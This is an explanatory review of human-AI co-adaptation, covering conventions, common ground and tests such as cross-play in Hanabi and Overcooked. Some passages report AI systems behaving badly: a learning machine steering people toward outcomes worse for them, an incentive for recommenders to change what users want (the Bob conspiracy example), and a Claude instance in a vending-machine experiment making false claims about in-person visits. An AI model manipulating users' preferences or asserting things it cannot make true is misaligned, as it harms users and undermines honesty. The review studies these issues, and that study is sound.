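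In the first experiment, with 20 people, a slow machine led to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its action alone. A fast machine responded to each of the person's movements almost at once, so the person could find the position that was best for them given the machine's response. This outcome, called a human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, was better for the person than the Nash equilibrium. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same shift online, with 30 people in each version of the experiment. People did better as the machine sped up, while the machine's results stayed about the same.

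Isa and colleagues also showed people the costs of nearby positions, and this moved the outcome back towards the Nash equilibrium. That may be because the display calculated those costs as if the machine's current action would stay the same. Someone who followed it would overlook how the machine would respond.

These results are compatible with the advice to keep decoders stable, though they seem to conflict with it. The fastest machine in these games followed a fixed rule, which was to give its own best response to wherever the person was. Because the rule stayed the same, people could learn it even though the machine's actions changed constantly, whereas updating a decoder changes the rule itself.

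In Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment, the machine adjusted its rule for responding to a person to improve its own results. In each round, it tried two slightly different rules, compared its results under each, and adjusted the rule in the direction that did better. Over repeated rounds, another 20 people moved towards the outcome that was best for the machine, though it was worse for them. They still chose roughly the best position available to them under each rule. The machine never estimated what they wanted, so a machine can predict and steer people's behaviour without any model of their goals.

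### Showing people what the robot has inferred

Some systems are designed to keep errors from building up in the loop. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, a robot arm moves in a way that shows its user, who steers it with a joystick, what goal the software has inferred. Suppose the user wants a tissue next to a cup. Even if the software has inferred this correctly, she will keep steering until she can see that it has.

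At each step, the software picks the action with the highest value of

λ × log[P(action | inferred goal) ÷ P(action | likeliest rival goal)] − distance left to the inferred goal

The probabilities describe how a person with each goal would steer. An action adds λ × log 3, or about 1.1λ, if someone who wants the tissue is three times as likely to take it as someone who wants the cup. When λ is 0, the arm just heads for the goal.

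The software also adjusts how much control she has. Her input normally makes up 60% of the combined movement. As the software becomes more confident and the arm gets closer to the inferred goal, her share falls to as little as 20%. If she lets go of the joystick, the arm continues by itself.

In a simulation with two goals close together, 20 people answered questions halfway through each trial and rated the system later.

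| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Correctly named the goal the robot had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without the legibility term, people were barely better than chance at naming the inferred goal. The strongest setting was the most intuitive but didn't improve collaboration further, and some participants found it too assertive. In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. The legible version raised the intuitiveness rating from 5.1 to 8.3 and lengthened the average trial from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

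These results show that people can read the robot's guess and hand over control when it is right. The researchers didn't directly test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, which is when correction matters most. A legible movement should make the mistake easier to notice, but by then the person may control only 20% of the movement when she tries to resist it. Her resistance is evidence of her real goal, so the software may become less confident and give control back. The studies don't show how quickly this would happen.

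### Learning signals that suit the person

Christie and colleagues' software adapts the robot's signals to each person. A driver may or may not take orange to mean aggressive, so the software tries signals, records what she does, and retrains as it goes. One neural network chooses the signals, a second predicts how she will respond, and a third tries to recover the hidden information from her actions. If the third succeeds, the signals are probably conveying that information to her. Both codes for the roof light would score equally well, and the system settles on whichever suits the driver.

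Starting from scratch, such a system could also learn an odd code, such as orange for aggressive, half-lit for defensive and off for something in between. A driver might learn this code eventually, but most people would expect the two extremes of the light to represent the two extremes of driving. Christie and colleagues build such expectations into training as priors. One prior penalises the system unless opposite meanings get opposite signals. This rules out the odd code but leaves both sensible ones, in which aggressive is either orange or off, and the system chooses between them based on the driver's behaviour.

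Fifteen people tried this system and two others, using signals from coloured bars to find hidden treasure and to avoid a car on a motorway. They made smaller errors with the new system in the treasure task, and the difference in collisions was borderline. The analysis seems to treat each attempt as independent, although the hundreds of attempts came from only 15 people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. For each task, participants also rated whether the signals were consistent, whether they were intuitive, and whether their own performance had improved. Only the consistency rating in the treasure task differed significantly.

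### Estimating whether a person will switch

In the switching example, the machine's best choice depends on how likely the person is to switch. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, have a robot estimate this while it works. They define a person's adaptability, α, as the probability that she adopts the robot's approach after a disagreement. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of a person and a robot turning a table together. If the robot turns it clockwise and the person turns it anticlockwise, α is the probability that she will turn it clockwise at the next step. The model assumes that people respond only to the robot's last few actions, and in the main experiment only to the most recent one.

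Suppose the robot initially considers five values of α, the person's adaptability, equally likely: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The two disagree once, and she clearly sticks to her own way. She does this with probability 1 − α, so by Bayes' rule the five values now have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The robot's average estimate of her adaptability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and if she insists again, it falls to about 0.17. In practice the robot must also infer what she is trying to do, because a push on a joystick may be ambiguous or accidental.

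The robot then weighs its preferred goal against the penalty for disagreeing with her. In the experiment, its preferred goal was worth 11 points, the other was worth 10, and each step of open disagreement carried a penalty of 0.32. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, the extra point offsets about three steps of disagreement. The robot therefore keeps pursuing its preferred goal if she seems likely to switch soon and otherwise follows her.

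Nikolaidis and colleagues had 51 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm as it cleared two bottles from a table. Each person did the task three times. They first chose which bottle to take, and the researchers then made the other one the robot's preferred goal. In one group the robot always went for its preferred bottle, in another it followed the person, and in the third it estimated how adaptable the person was. In the third group, 9 of 16 people guided the arm to the robot's bottle on the last trial, and 12 did so at least once. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed them ever changed bottles, so the robot's behaviour probably caused the changes in the third group.

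People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them. They didn't trust it significantly less than the one that obeyed, though with groups this small, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), which summarizes this and two other experiments, also reports that teams did better when both sides adapted than when only the robot did, with similar levels of trust.

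However, "better" meant reaching the goal that the researchers had given the robot. The bottles stood symmetrically, and the robot's goal was always the bottle that the person hadn't chosen. The people who switched may have assumed that the robot knew something, or may just have found it easier to go along. This method could help someone if the robot knew that one bottle was too heavy, but it would work just as well if the robot's preference were mistaken.

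### When adaptation changes what people want

The people who switched bottles may have changed only what they did, but over a longer period a system can also change what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the system does. They attribute a change to the system's influence if it wouldn't have happened had the system done nothing.

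In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob originally rates being shown them at −100, but once converted he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he originally wanted it never to do so.

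A designer could count Bob's judgements differently. The table shows what the system would then do. Unless otherwise noted, Bob starts with his original views.

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans three or more steps ahead | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even in one step | His earlier wishes count for nothing |
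| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one | He can't change his mind |
| Bob's at each moment, planning one step ahead | Leaves him alone | It can still favour clickbait, which pays off at once |
| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Does nothing | It often rules out all useful help |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time resemble the first row, and that training on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the second. Even the third row doesn't reliably protect a person's original wishes. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet even though it won't make him happy. A system that serves this wish encourages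 him to become one, and he hates it.

These examples are invented, so they show that the incentive can exist but not how often real systems change what people want. The mathematics also can't determine which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can describe influence that seems welcome, and people often use a tutor or a therapy chatbot because they want to change. A system therefore shouldn't always serve a person's original preference.

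In the 2026 experiment, a platform ran a temporary campaign, and people's engagement stayed different afterwards. Some people may have come to want different things, but others may have kept a habit, or the recommender system may have continued to show them different content. Engagement figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What a good fit shows

The same difficulty arises even when researchers record every movement. Madduri and colleagues (2026) had people control a cursor with electrical signals from their muscles while a decoder adapted to them. They estimated how each person's muscle activity depended on the position of the cursor and target, and interpreted changes in this estimate as the person adapting. In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) replies that such data don't generally reveal how the person adapted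 or what she was trying to achieve.

Suppose, for example, that a woman's effort equals her distance from the target in centimetres, up to a maximum of 10. With a poor decoder, the cursor is usually about 20 centimetres away, so her effort is 10, or about half the distance. With a better decoder, the cursor stays within 10 centimetres, and her effort equals the distance. A straight-line estimate would show her becoming about twice as responsive, although she has followed the same rule throughout. Waggoner also proves that people who behave differently can produce identical estimates. He suggests adding random changes to the decoder, which would help to separate a person's responses from the effects of the loop. Madduri and colleagues may still be right about how people adapted, but his comment shows that their estimates are also compatible with other explanations.

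The same problem arises with preferences in recommender systems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listener enjoys 80% of folk songs and 50% of dance songs, and a music app plays her only dance. If the app learns her taste and switches to folk, she will enjoy 80% of what it plays. If it keeps playing dance until she has grown to like 80% of it, she will also enjoy 80%. The app's choices suit her equally well in both cases, but it learned her original taste only in the first.

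In the bottle experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues asked people to choose a bottle before the robot began to help, so they knew what each person had originally wanted. Software given only the last trial's data would have recorded nine people as wanting the bottle they had first turned down.

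## Is a working convention the same as shared understanding?

A machine whose choices suit a person may have learned what she wants, or the two may only have settled into a convention. Some philosophers think this difference is smaller than it looks, because people also come to understand each other largely by following shared norms. Whether they are right depends partly on what a convention is.

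### Lewis's account of convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the most influential account of conventions in his book *Convention* (1969). He starts with coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. For example, two friends want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally. A convention is a solution that sustains itself, because nobody has a reason to depart from it while the others follow it.

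The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition, which has five conditions. The table applies them to the listener who skips songs so that her music app will play fewer like them. In a group of two, "everyone else" means the other party.

| Lewis's condition | The listener | The app |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone conforms | She skips a song when she wants fewer like it | It plays fewer such songs after a skip |
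| Everyone expects everyone else to conform | She expects fewer such songs | It predicts her skips |
| Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the outcomes | She wants a varied evening | It scores better if she keeps listening |
| Everyone prefers general conformity if nearly everyone conforms | A skip is a poor signal if the app ignores it | It predicts worse if she skips at random |
| Everyone would prefer some other regularity if nearly everyone followed that | She could use skips to save songs for later | It could have learned that code from her behaviour |

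The app meets the first condition easily. It meets the others only if a prediction counts as an expectation and a score counts as a preference. Its owner's interests may also conflict with the listener's, for example if some songs are cheaper to license. The economist Robert Sugden argues that conventions can survive such conflicts. People can settle, for instance, on letting whoever already has something keep it, even though each would prefer the others to give way.

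Lewis also requires the five conditions to be common knowledge, which is harder for the app to meet. Suppose every student in a class knows that the teacher will be late, but each thinks nobody else does. If one of them announces it, everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains how Lewis keeps this from requiring infinitely many thoughts. He needs only a public event that gives everyone reason to believe that the event happened, that everyone else has reason to believe it happened, and that some further fact follows from it. People can then work out as many levels as they need.

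An app could try to supply such an event by displaying "You'll hear less like this" after each skip. But Lewis assumes that people know they share "rationality, inductive standards and background information", and a listener and an app may not share these. The listener may take "like this" to mean the singer, while the app groups songs by who else skipped them, so even a public message can give her the wrong idea of which songs she will hear less often. Many users have only a folk theory of what their skips do, so a person and a recommender system will rarely have a convention in Lewis's strict sense.

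The definition may be at fault. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have both attacked its common-knowledge requirement. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language still seems conventional, although they don't know they could have had another. Ruth Millikan goes further and defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent, whether or not they have thought about it. An app that retrains on its users' past skips comes close to reproducing a pattern in this way. In experiments with simple signalling games, small groups have also behaved much as predicted by models in which people reason very little.

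On these looser accounts, a person and a machine can share a convention. But even Lewis's strict version doesn't guarantee that they understand each other. He later regretted the term "common knowledge", because what people have reason to believe in this way might be false.

### Common ground

Lewis's account covers regularities that people follow repeatedly. Herbert Clark, a psychologist, studied how people make sure they have understood each other in a single conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, discuss an exchange in which Alan asks Barbara about a car. She doesn't quite catch the question and says "have a car?" She answers no only after he says "yeah". By then both believe she has understood the question, so it becomes part of their common ground, the information they take themselves to share. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*,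 argue that speaker and listener have to build this ground together, because uttering the right sentence isn't enough.

People can't achieve perfect understanding, so they aim to understand each other well enough for their current purposes. How much checking this takes depends on what is at stake. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of Don, who is due to meet Michael at a restaurant. If Don will be sitting at the bar anyway, he needs less evidence that Michael has understood the arrangement than if Michael has to be on time.

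Taking part in a conversation also matters. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) found that people referred to figures less efficiently with a new partner than with one who had taken part in an earlier conversation about them. They treated a new partner who had only overheard that conversation much like one who knew nothing about it. An assistant that can ask "Do you mean the cheapest fare?" is in a better position than a recommender system that learns from activity logs, which is more like the person who overheard.

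A convention can last for years without anyone checking what the other party takes it to mean, whereas common ground depends on such checks. But people stop checking once they understand each other well enough for their current task, so differences that affect only a later task can remain.

### Two hundred approved bookings

A traveller has an assistant that books her flights, and she wants the cheapest one each time. The assistant might be following either of two rules: book the cheapest flight, or book the first one listed. The booking site lists flights by price, so the two rules always pick the same flight. She has approved 200 bookings. If the rules were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

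P(cheapest | bookings) ÷ P(first | bookings) = (0.5 × 1²⁰⁰) ÷ (0.5 × 1²⁰⁰) = 1

Each rule predicted every booking with certainty, so the rules are still equally likely. The record does rule out many other possibilities. For example, an assistant that picked at random from the top three flights would have a 1 in 243 chance of booking the cheapest five times running. The traveller can therefore be almost sure that the assistant will do what she wants as long as the site stays the same, but she has learned nothing about which of these rules it follows.

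Then the site starts to sort by duration.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Place in the old list | Place in the new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | £80 | 7 hours | 1 | 3 |
| Midday | £95 | 5 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Evening | £140 | 2 hours | 3 | 1 |

An assistant that looks for the cheapest flight still books the morning one, but an assistant that takes the first flight listed books the evening one, which costs £60 more.

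Lewis's definition doesn't determine which rule was the convention, because it defines a convention for a recurring situation. In this case the list was always sorted by price, so "book the cheapest" and "book the first" described the same behaviour. Sugden points out that any learner faces this problem, because there are many ways to extend a past pattern. Two parties who want to keep coordinating must extend it in the same way, which is a second coordination problem. The traveller and the assistant had coordinated 200 times without having to solve it.

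If the assistant learns from her approvals, they don't help either, because every approval rewarded both rules equally. Some variety in the results would help. If the site put a more expensive, sponsored flight at the top in one search out of 100, the chance of 200 searches without one would be about 13%. At one in 1,000, it would be about 82%. So how long a convention can hide a difference depends on how varied everyday use is and whether the person notices when something unusual happens.

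### How an attribution can come true

A human clerk might have made the same 200 bookings by clicking on the top flight without thinking much about why. The traveller then tells a colleague, in front of the clerk, that he always finds her the cheapest flight. He now knows what she expects and would be embarrassed to be caught doing anything else. When the site changes the order of its flights, he looks for the lowest price. If he forgets, she complains, and he apologises and changes the booking.

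Before she spoke, there may have been no fact about which rule he was following. Afterwards, her description is true of him, partly because she gave it. This is the best case for thinking that a convention is enough for shared understanding once people hold each other to it. On the regulative view, which McGeer defends in *Mind-making practices* and Zawidzki shares, people form their minds partly by holding themselves to shared norms. If believing or wanting something is largely a disposition to act in certain ways, people who train themselves to act in those ways come to believe or want it. Saying that they believe or want it is then true, as well as useful for predicting what they do.

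This could also explain how understanding extends to new situations. The norm "find her the cheapest flight" applies however the site sorts its list, so a clerk trying to satisfy it will adjust without being told.

Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms, because people know that others expect and want them to conform. Margaret Gilbert replies that rational agents could in principle maintain one of his conventions without regarding it as a norm or criticising anyone who broke it. In her account, people who share a convention have jointly accepted a principle, so each is answerable to the others for following it. The traveller and the clerk have something like this joint acceptance, but 200 bookings don't show that the traveller and the software do.

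The argument depends on three conditions. The clerk must be sensitive to the norm, which means he treats an expensive booking as a mistake even if nobody objects. Others must correct him when he departs from it. When something goes wrong, he and the traveller must be able to repair it.

Correction can't start until somebody detects a departure, and there was none in 200 bookings. The clerk overcame this only because the traveller told him what she thought he was doing and he understood her. So the regulative view still depends on people interpreting each other. De Bruin, who builds on McGeer's account of self-regulation, reaches a similar conclusion. To regulate herself, a person sometimes has to observe herself as she would observe someone else, which involves mindreading. He gives mindreading a place alongside mindshaping, and questions whether most proponents of mindshaping are right to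 assume that folk psychology isn't about reading minds from the outside. That seems right, but it weakens the regulative argument, because holding people to norms then reduces the guesswork without removing it. The clerk might take "cheapest" to mean the lowest fare while the traveller includes the baggage fee, and neither will find out if she never checks in a bag.

### Can people hold a machine to a norm?

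An assistant built on a language model can do some of what the clerk does. If the traveller writes that she wants the lowest price regardless of how the site sorts its list, the assistant can confirm this, change the booking and check the price next time. This is much closer to Alan and Barbara's exchange than anything a listener can do by skipping songs.

But the correction may not last. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, notes that what a language model picks up from a user is often confined to one conversation or, if the system has a memory, to one account. People, by contrast, carry norms from one encounter to the next and correct strangers as well as friends. Developers can change a model for everyone by retraining it, but if all their examples come from sites that sort by price, they will reward both rules, as the traveller did.

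A recommender system is further from meeting the conditions. It changes its predictions after a user selects "Not interested", but this doesn't show that it treats the earlier recommendation as a mistake by any standard it is trying to meet. It wouldn't necessarily need language to meet the conditions, since *The Folk Psychological Spiral* argues that explaining behaviour also regulates it, and that this regulation doesn't depend on language.

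Self-regulation is harder to judge. On McGeer's account, someone who says "I have quit" commits himself to making it true. Shevlin describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude run a vending-machine business in its offices. The model claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so it could not make either statement true. One strange episode with an older model doesn't show that assistants can never live up to what they say. An assistant that says "I always check the price" and then does so in every new setting would meet this part of the requirement.

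Dorsch thinks that people could eventually mindshape a social robot. Such a robot might learn to represent psychological states, read its own mind as well as other people's, and know itself by the norms it is supposed to meet. Nobody has built a robot that does all of this, so the argument is about what is possible. Dorsch also thinks that the robot might then qualify as a moral and legal person. He urges caution because its welfare would require care and attention that people already owe to other humans, animals and the environment. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) raises another difficulty: if AI systems are persons, it may be wrong to try to control and align them. So if a machine fully met the conditions of the regulative argument, people might no longer have the right to shape it as they pleased.

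### Does a language model have beliefs and desires to shape?

Mindshaping in Zawidzki's sense has to change minds as well as behaviour, so it can't work on a machine that has no beliefs or desires. Lewis's later account of language also depends on belief. It holds that a community uses a language if its members have a convention of being truthful and trusting in that language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being truthful means uttering a sentence only if one believes what it means, and being trusting means believing what one hears. An assistant without beliefs could produce the right sentences but couldn't be a party to this convention.

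In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) divide the question in two. They first ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and answer yes. One of their examples is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. A second program, called a probe, used the model's internal activity to work out whether each square was black, white or empty, and was wrong only 1.7% of the time. A probe might find information that the model doesn't use, so researchers also edit such internal states and check whether the model's output changes to match.

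They then ask whether the models have dispositions to act that are stable enough to count as pursuing goals. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive. An assistant that has worked for one person for months provides more evidence than a model that answers isolated questions. But stable behaviour alone wouldn't show which goal the assistant had, as the 200 bookings illustrate.

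The answer also depends on what beliefs and desires are. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has them if attributing them is a useful way to explain and predict its behaviour. Realists such as Jerry Fodor also require the right kind of internal structure, so on their view a system could behave exactly like a believer without being one. Shevlin suggests that belief may come in degrees along several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other beliefs. Language models could then have something like beliefs, though not quite as people do.

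An interpretationist can treat the two assistants as having different desires, even though the same attribution predicted all 200 bookings. Dennett holds that good attributions pick out real patterns in behaviour, and it is natural to include in a pattern what the system would do if the list changed. The attribution "it wants the cheapest flight" is then false of an assistant that always takes the first flight listed. A realist could go further and deny that two assistants share a desire even if they would book the same flight in every possible situation. The two views therefore disagree about what shared understanding requires beyond agreement in new situations, but both imply that a convention that works only in familiar situations is not enough.

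A third position is that language models only play roles. Shevlin objects that when an actor plays an angry man, the actor's real intentions explain what the character does, so something must also explain a model's role-playing. If there is an "actor" behind the assistant, correcting the assistant might change only the part the actor plays in that conversation. Asking the model what it wants won't resolve this, because a model trained on human writing would talk about its beliefs and desires whether or not it had any.

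### Do people share anything more than conventions?

In the flight example, the traveller has no better evidence about the clerk's understanding than about the AI system's. His 200 bookings also fit both rules, and she can't see which one he is following. Friends can go for years without finding out that they mean different things by "I'll be there soon". But a difference can exist without being detected. Some clerks would have noticed the new order and some wouldn't, and the traveller would care which kind she had. Even if all human understanding rests on conventions, some pairs of people extend them to new cases in the same way and others don't.

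Another reply is that shared biology and upbringing make hidden differences between people smaller. This could matter a great deal in the flight example, because the bookings don't change the odds between the two rules, so the traveller's confidence should depend on how likely each rule was beforehand. If she has good reason to think that nine clerks in ten would look for the cheapest flight, she should still be 90% sure after 200 bookings. She and the clerk both know what money is for, and both have probably complained about fares. She has less to go on when she estimates the odds for a machine.

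But biology and upbringing don't always favour the reading she hopes for. People often click on the top result out of habit, and a clerk who earns commission may have different motives from the customer. A language model also has some connection to human purposes, since it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing in which people look for cheap flights. Shevlin imagines aliens who have no feelings or sensations like ours but have built an industrial civilisation, and argues that people would still have to interpret them as having beliefs and desires. A shared biology therefore helps, but it may not be necessary. This reply is strongest for ordinary human purposes such as saving money, and weaker where people's purposes differ or where nobody knows what a model's training rewarded.

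The last reply is that a convention is enough for many tasks. Clark's work supports this, since people stop checking once they have understood each other well enough. If the order of the list changes for one booking in 200, and the mistake costs £60, the hidden difference costs the traveller an average of 30p per booking, which is hardly worth a minute of her time to ask about. If the mistake cost £2,000, the average would be £10, and she should ask.

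This works when the situation rarely changes and mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice and undo. It fails when people rely on the record for a task it never covered. After 200 good flights, the traveller might let the assistant book her hotels too. If the hotel site lists the rooms that earn it the most commission first, an assistant that takes the first result will book those, and she could not have predicted this from its record with flights.

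## Which tests can tell shared understanding from a convention?

If a convention and a shared understanding would produce the same behaviour, watching more of that behaviour can't distinguish them. A test has to create a case where their results would differ. Researchers can replace one partner, change the situation, ask each side to predict the other, or look inside the machine for its estimate of the user.

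### Changing the partner

Suppose engineers train each of four self-driving cars with its own simulated driver, using a roof light to signal the car's driving style. By chance, two of the cars use orange for aggressive and two use it for defensive. Every car communicates perfectly with the driver it trained with. If the engineers swap the drivers, only four of the twelve possible new pairings share a code, and the other eight fail.

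Testing agents with the partners they trained with, often copies of themselves, is called self-play. In cross-play, researchers pair agents that trained separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual definition. If A and B are two separately trained teams of two players, and J is the average score of a pair, then

XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

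where A₁ is the first player from team A and B₂ is the second player from team B. The average self-play score minus the average cross-play score shows how much the agents depend on conventions that only their own partners know. For the cars, this gap is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

Much of the research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can communicate about the cards only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number, and the highest possible score is 25. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores for two-player games. The table shows the scores for three of the learned agents. These scores come from different studies, so they are only roughly comparable.

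| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | Not reported |
| SAD, also trained to predict the status of its own cards | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The three are almost equally good in self-play, but SAD is nearly useless with a stranger. Agents like it develop private codes, such as using a hint about red or yellow to mean that the partner's newest card is safe to play. Other-Play's training discourages codes that depend on an arbitrary choice between equivalent options, such as two colours. The second row shows that even a high cross-play score doesn't guarantee that an agent will work well with people, because separately trained copies can share habits that people don't have.

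Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer. The scores didn't differ significantly, but people strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. One participant complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Three people reached 24 points with Other-Play, one short of a perfect game. They scored much higher with it overall than with SmartBot, but all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

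The cooking game Overcooked shows how people can hide an agent's failure to coordinate. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they make and deliver onion soup. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested agents with 60 people in five kitchens. Some agents had trained only with other agents, and some with a simple imitation of human players. Those trained with the imitation scored higher in three kitchens and about as high as the best of the others in the remaining two.

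An agent may do well with a new human partner because the person has learned the agent's convention within minutes. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained only with other agents usually kept to one direction for each part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these agents did less badly with real people than with simulated ones because the real people could adapt. To check whether the person is adapting, researchers could compare the start of a game with the end, or add a partner who never adapts.

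Passing a cross-play test shows that a pair's success didn't depend on a private convention, but the pair could still be relying on a public one. For example, two British drivers who have never met will both keep left without knowing anything about each other's plans. Failing the test shows that something about the original partner mattered, but it doesn't show that the original pair misunderstood each other, since old friends who understand each other well may still use shorthand that a stranger can't follow.

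### Coordination with new partners in 2025 and 2026

People get on better with more recent agents. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play Hanabi with two of eight agents. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. The most basic version of this method produces an agent that relies on the facts of the game and ignores what a hint might mean by convention.

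SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time. The paper presents this as agreeing with the 2021 study, but that study found a clear preference for SmartBot. The preference may therefore depend on who is playing and how researchers ask about it.

Success was again only weakly related to how people rated the agents. The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent was only 0.20, excluding an agent that played at random. An agent's cross-play score with agents built by other methods had almost no correlation with its rating (0.05, not significant). People seemed to react more to visible blunders. They could press a button when they found a move questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed a played card were for cards the agent could have known to be unplayable.

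In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people played with an agent designed to adapt to its partner's strategy. Teams with this agent scored higher than teams with either of two other agents, and people trusted it more than they trusted one of those two.

Researchers still use cross-play between agents as a cheap substitute for tests with people. They usually train one program several times with different random starting points and pair the resulting agents. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this misses failures that would appear if different engineers had written the programs. They trained 176 agents with 22 variants of Other-Play and kept the 11 variants that could play competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from others, not a meaningful difference. But they tested only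 one method in one game, and all the variants shared the same basic design.

According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play scores predict how well agents perform with people. The paper describes a 100-person study that would test this, but the study had not yet taken place.

### Changing the situation

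When rival goals lead to the same actions, introducing a new partner can't reveal the difference between them. The situation has to change so that the goals lead to different actions, as when the flight-booking site changed the order of its list.

Suppose a household robot puts away the shopping. The supermarket packs chilled food in blue bags, and the robot has always put everything from the blue bags in the fridge. It may be following the rule "chilled food goes in the fridge" or the rule "blue bags go in the fridge". Its owner can find out by putting the butter in a paper bag. If the robot follows either rule correctly 95% of the time, seeing the butter go into the fridge multiplies the odds on the first rule by

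P(fridge | chilled-food rule) ÷ P(fridge | blue-bag rule) = 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19

If the two rules were equally likely before, the first now has a probability of 95%.

A failure is harder to interpret. If the butter ends up in a cupboard, the robot may be following the blue-bag rule, or it may be trying to put chilled food in the fridge but failing to recognise butter. The owner would need to check separately whether it can recognise butter.

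In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) changed partners and situations together. In one of their tasks, two agents on a grid must meet at one of two goals. Every method worked with familiar partners and goal locations. Agents trained with fixed locations failed when the goals moved. Agents trained with many locations, but only with themselves, handled new locations well but did worse with new partners. When both changed, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with varied locations and partners. An agent can therefore pass a test that changes only the partner or only the situation, and still fail when both change.

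Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent on many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Zhang and colleagues combined this idea with a varied group of training partners and tested the result in Overcooked with 73 people. Each person played with the new agent and five others, in kitchens the new agent had never seen. It scored significantly higher than all five, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

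This is good evidence that the agent learned more than a routine for one kitchen. But the tests with people used only two kitchens, and the game gives points for every delivered soup. An agent whose goal is to feed people and an agent whose only goal is to earn points would behave alike in any number of kitchens like these. To tell them apart, researchers would need a kitchen where a soup that nobody wants still earns points.

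### Asking each side to predict the other

A person who understands what a machine is trying to do should be able to predict its behaviour in cases she hasn't seen. The robot's owner could say where she expects the butter to go before the robot unpacks it. If she is wrong, she has found a misunderstanding with little trouble. The same test works with the machine predicting the person.

Carroll and colleagues used their agents' strategies to predict what people would do. Agents that had trained only with other agents predicted people poorly, because they had learned to work with partners like themselves. The model trained to imitate human players predicted people much better. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on the partner's move. The agent predicted people's moves better than chance, and it was more accurate with skilled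 players than with unskilled ones.

Skilled players of the cooking game Overcooked take efficient routes, so an agent can predict their steps fairly well without a detailed model of their intentions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's internal state captures a partner's general skill level rather than specific intentions. A prediction test is most informative when the situation is new and different goals would lead to different actions. In a familiar situation, an observer can pass the test just by knowing the convention.

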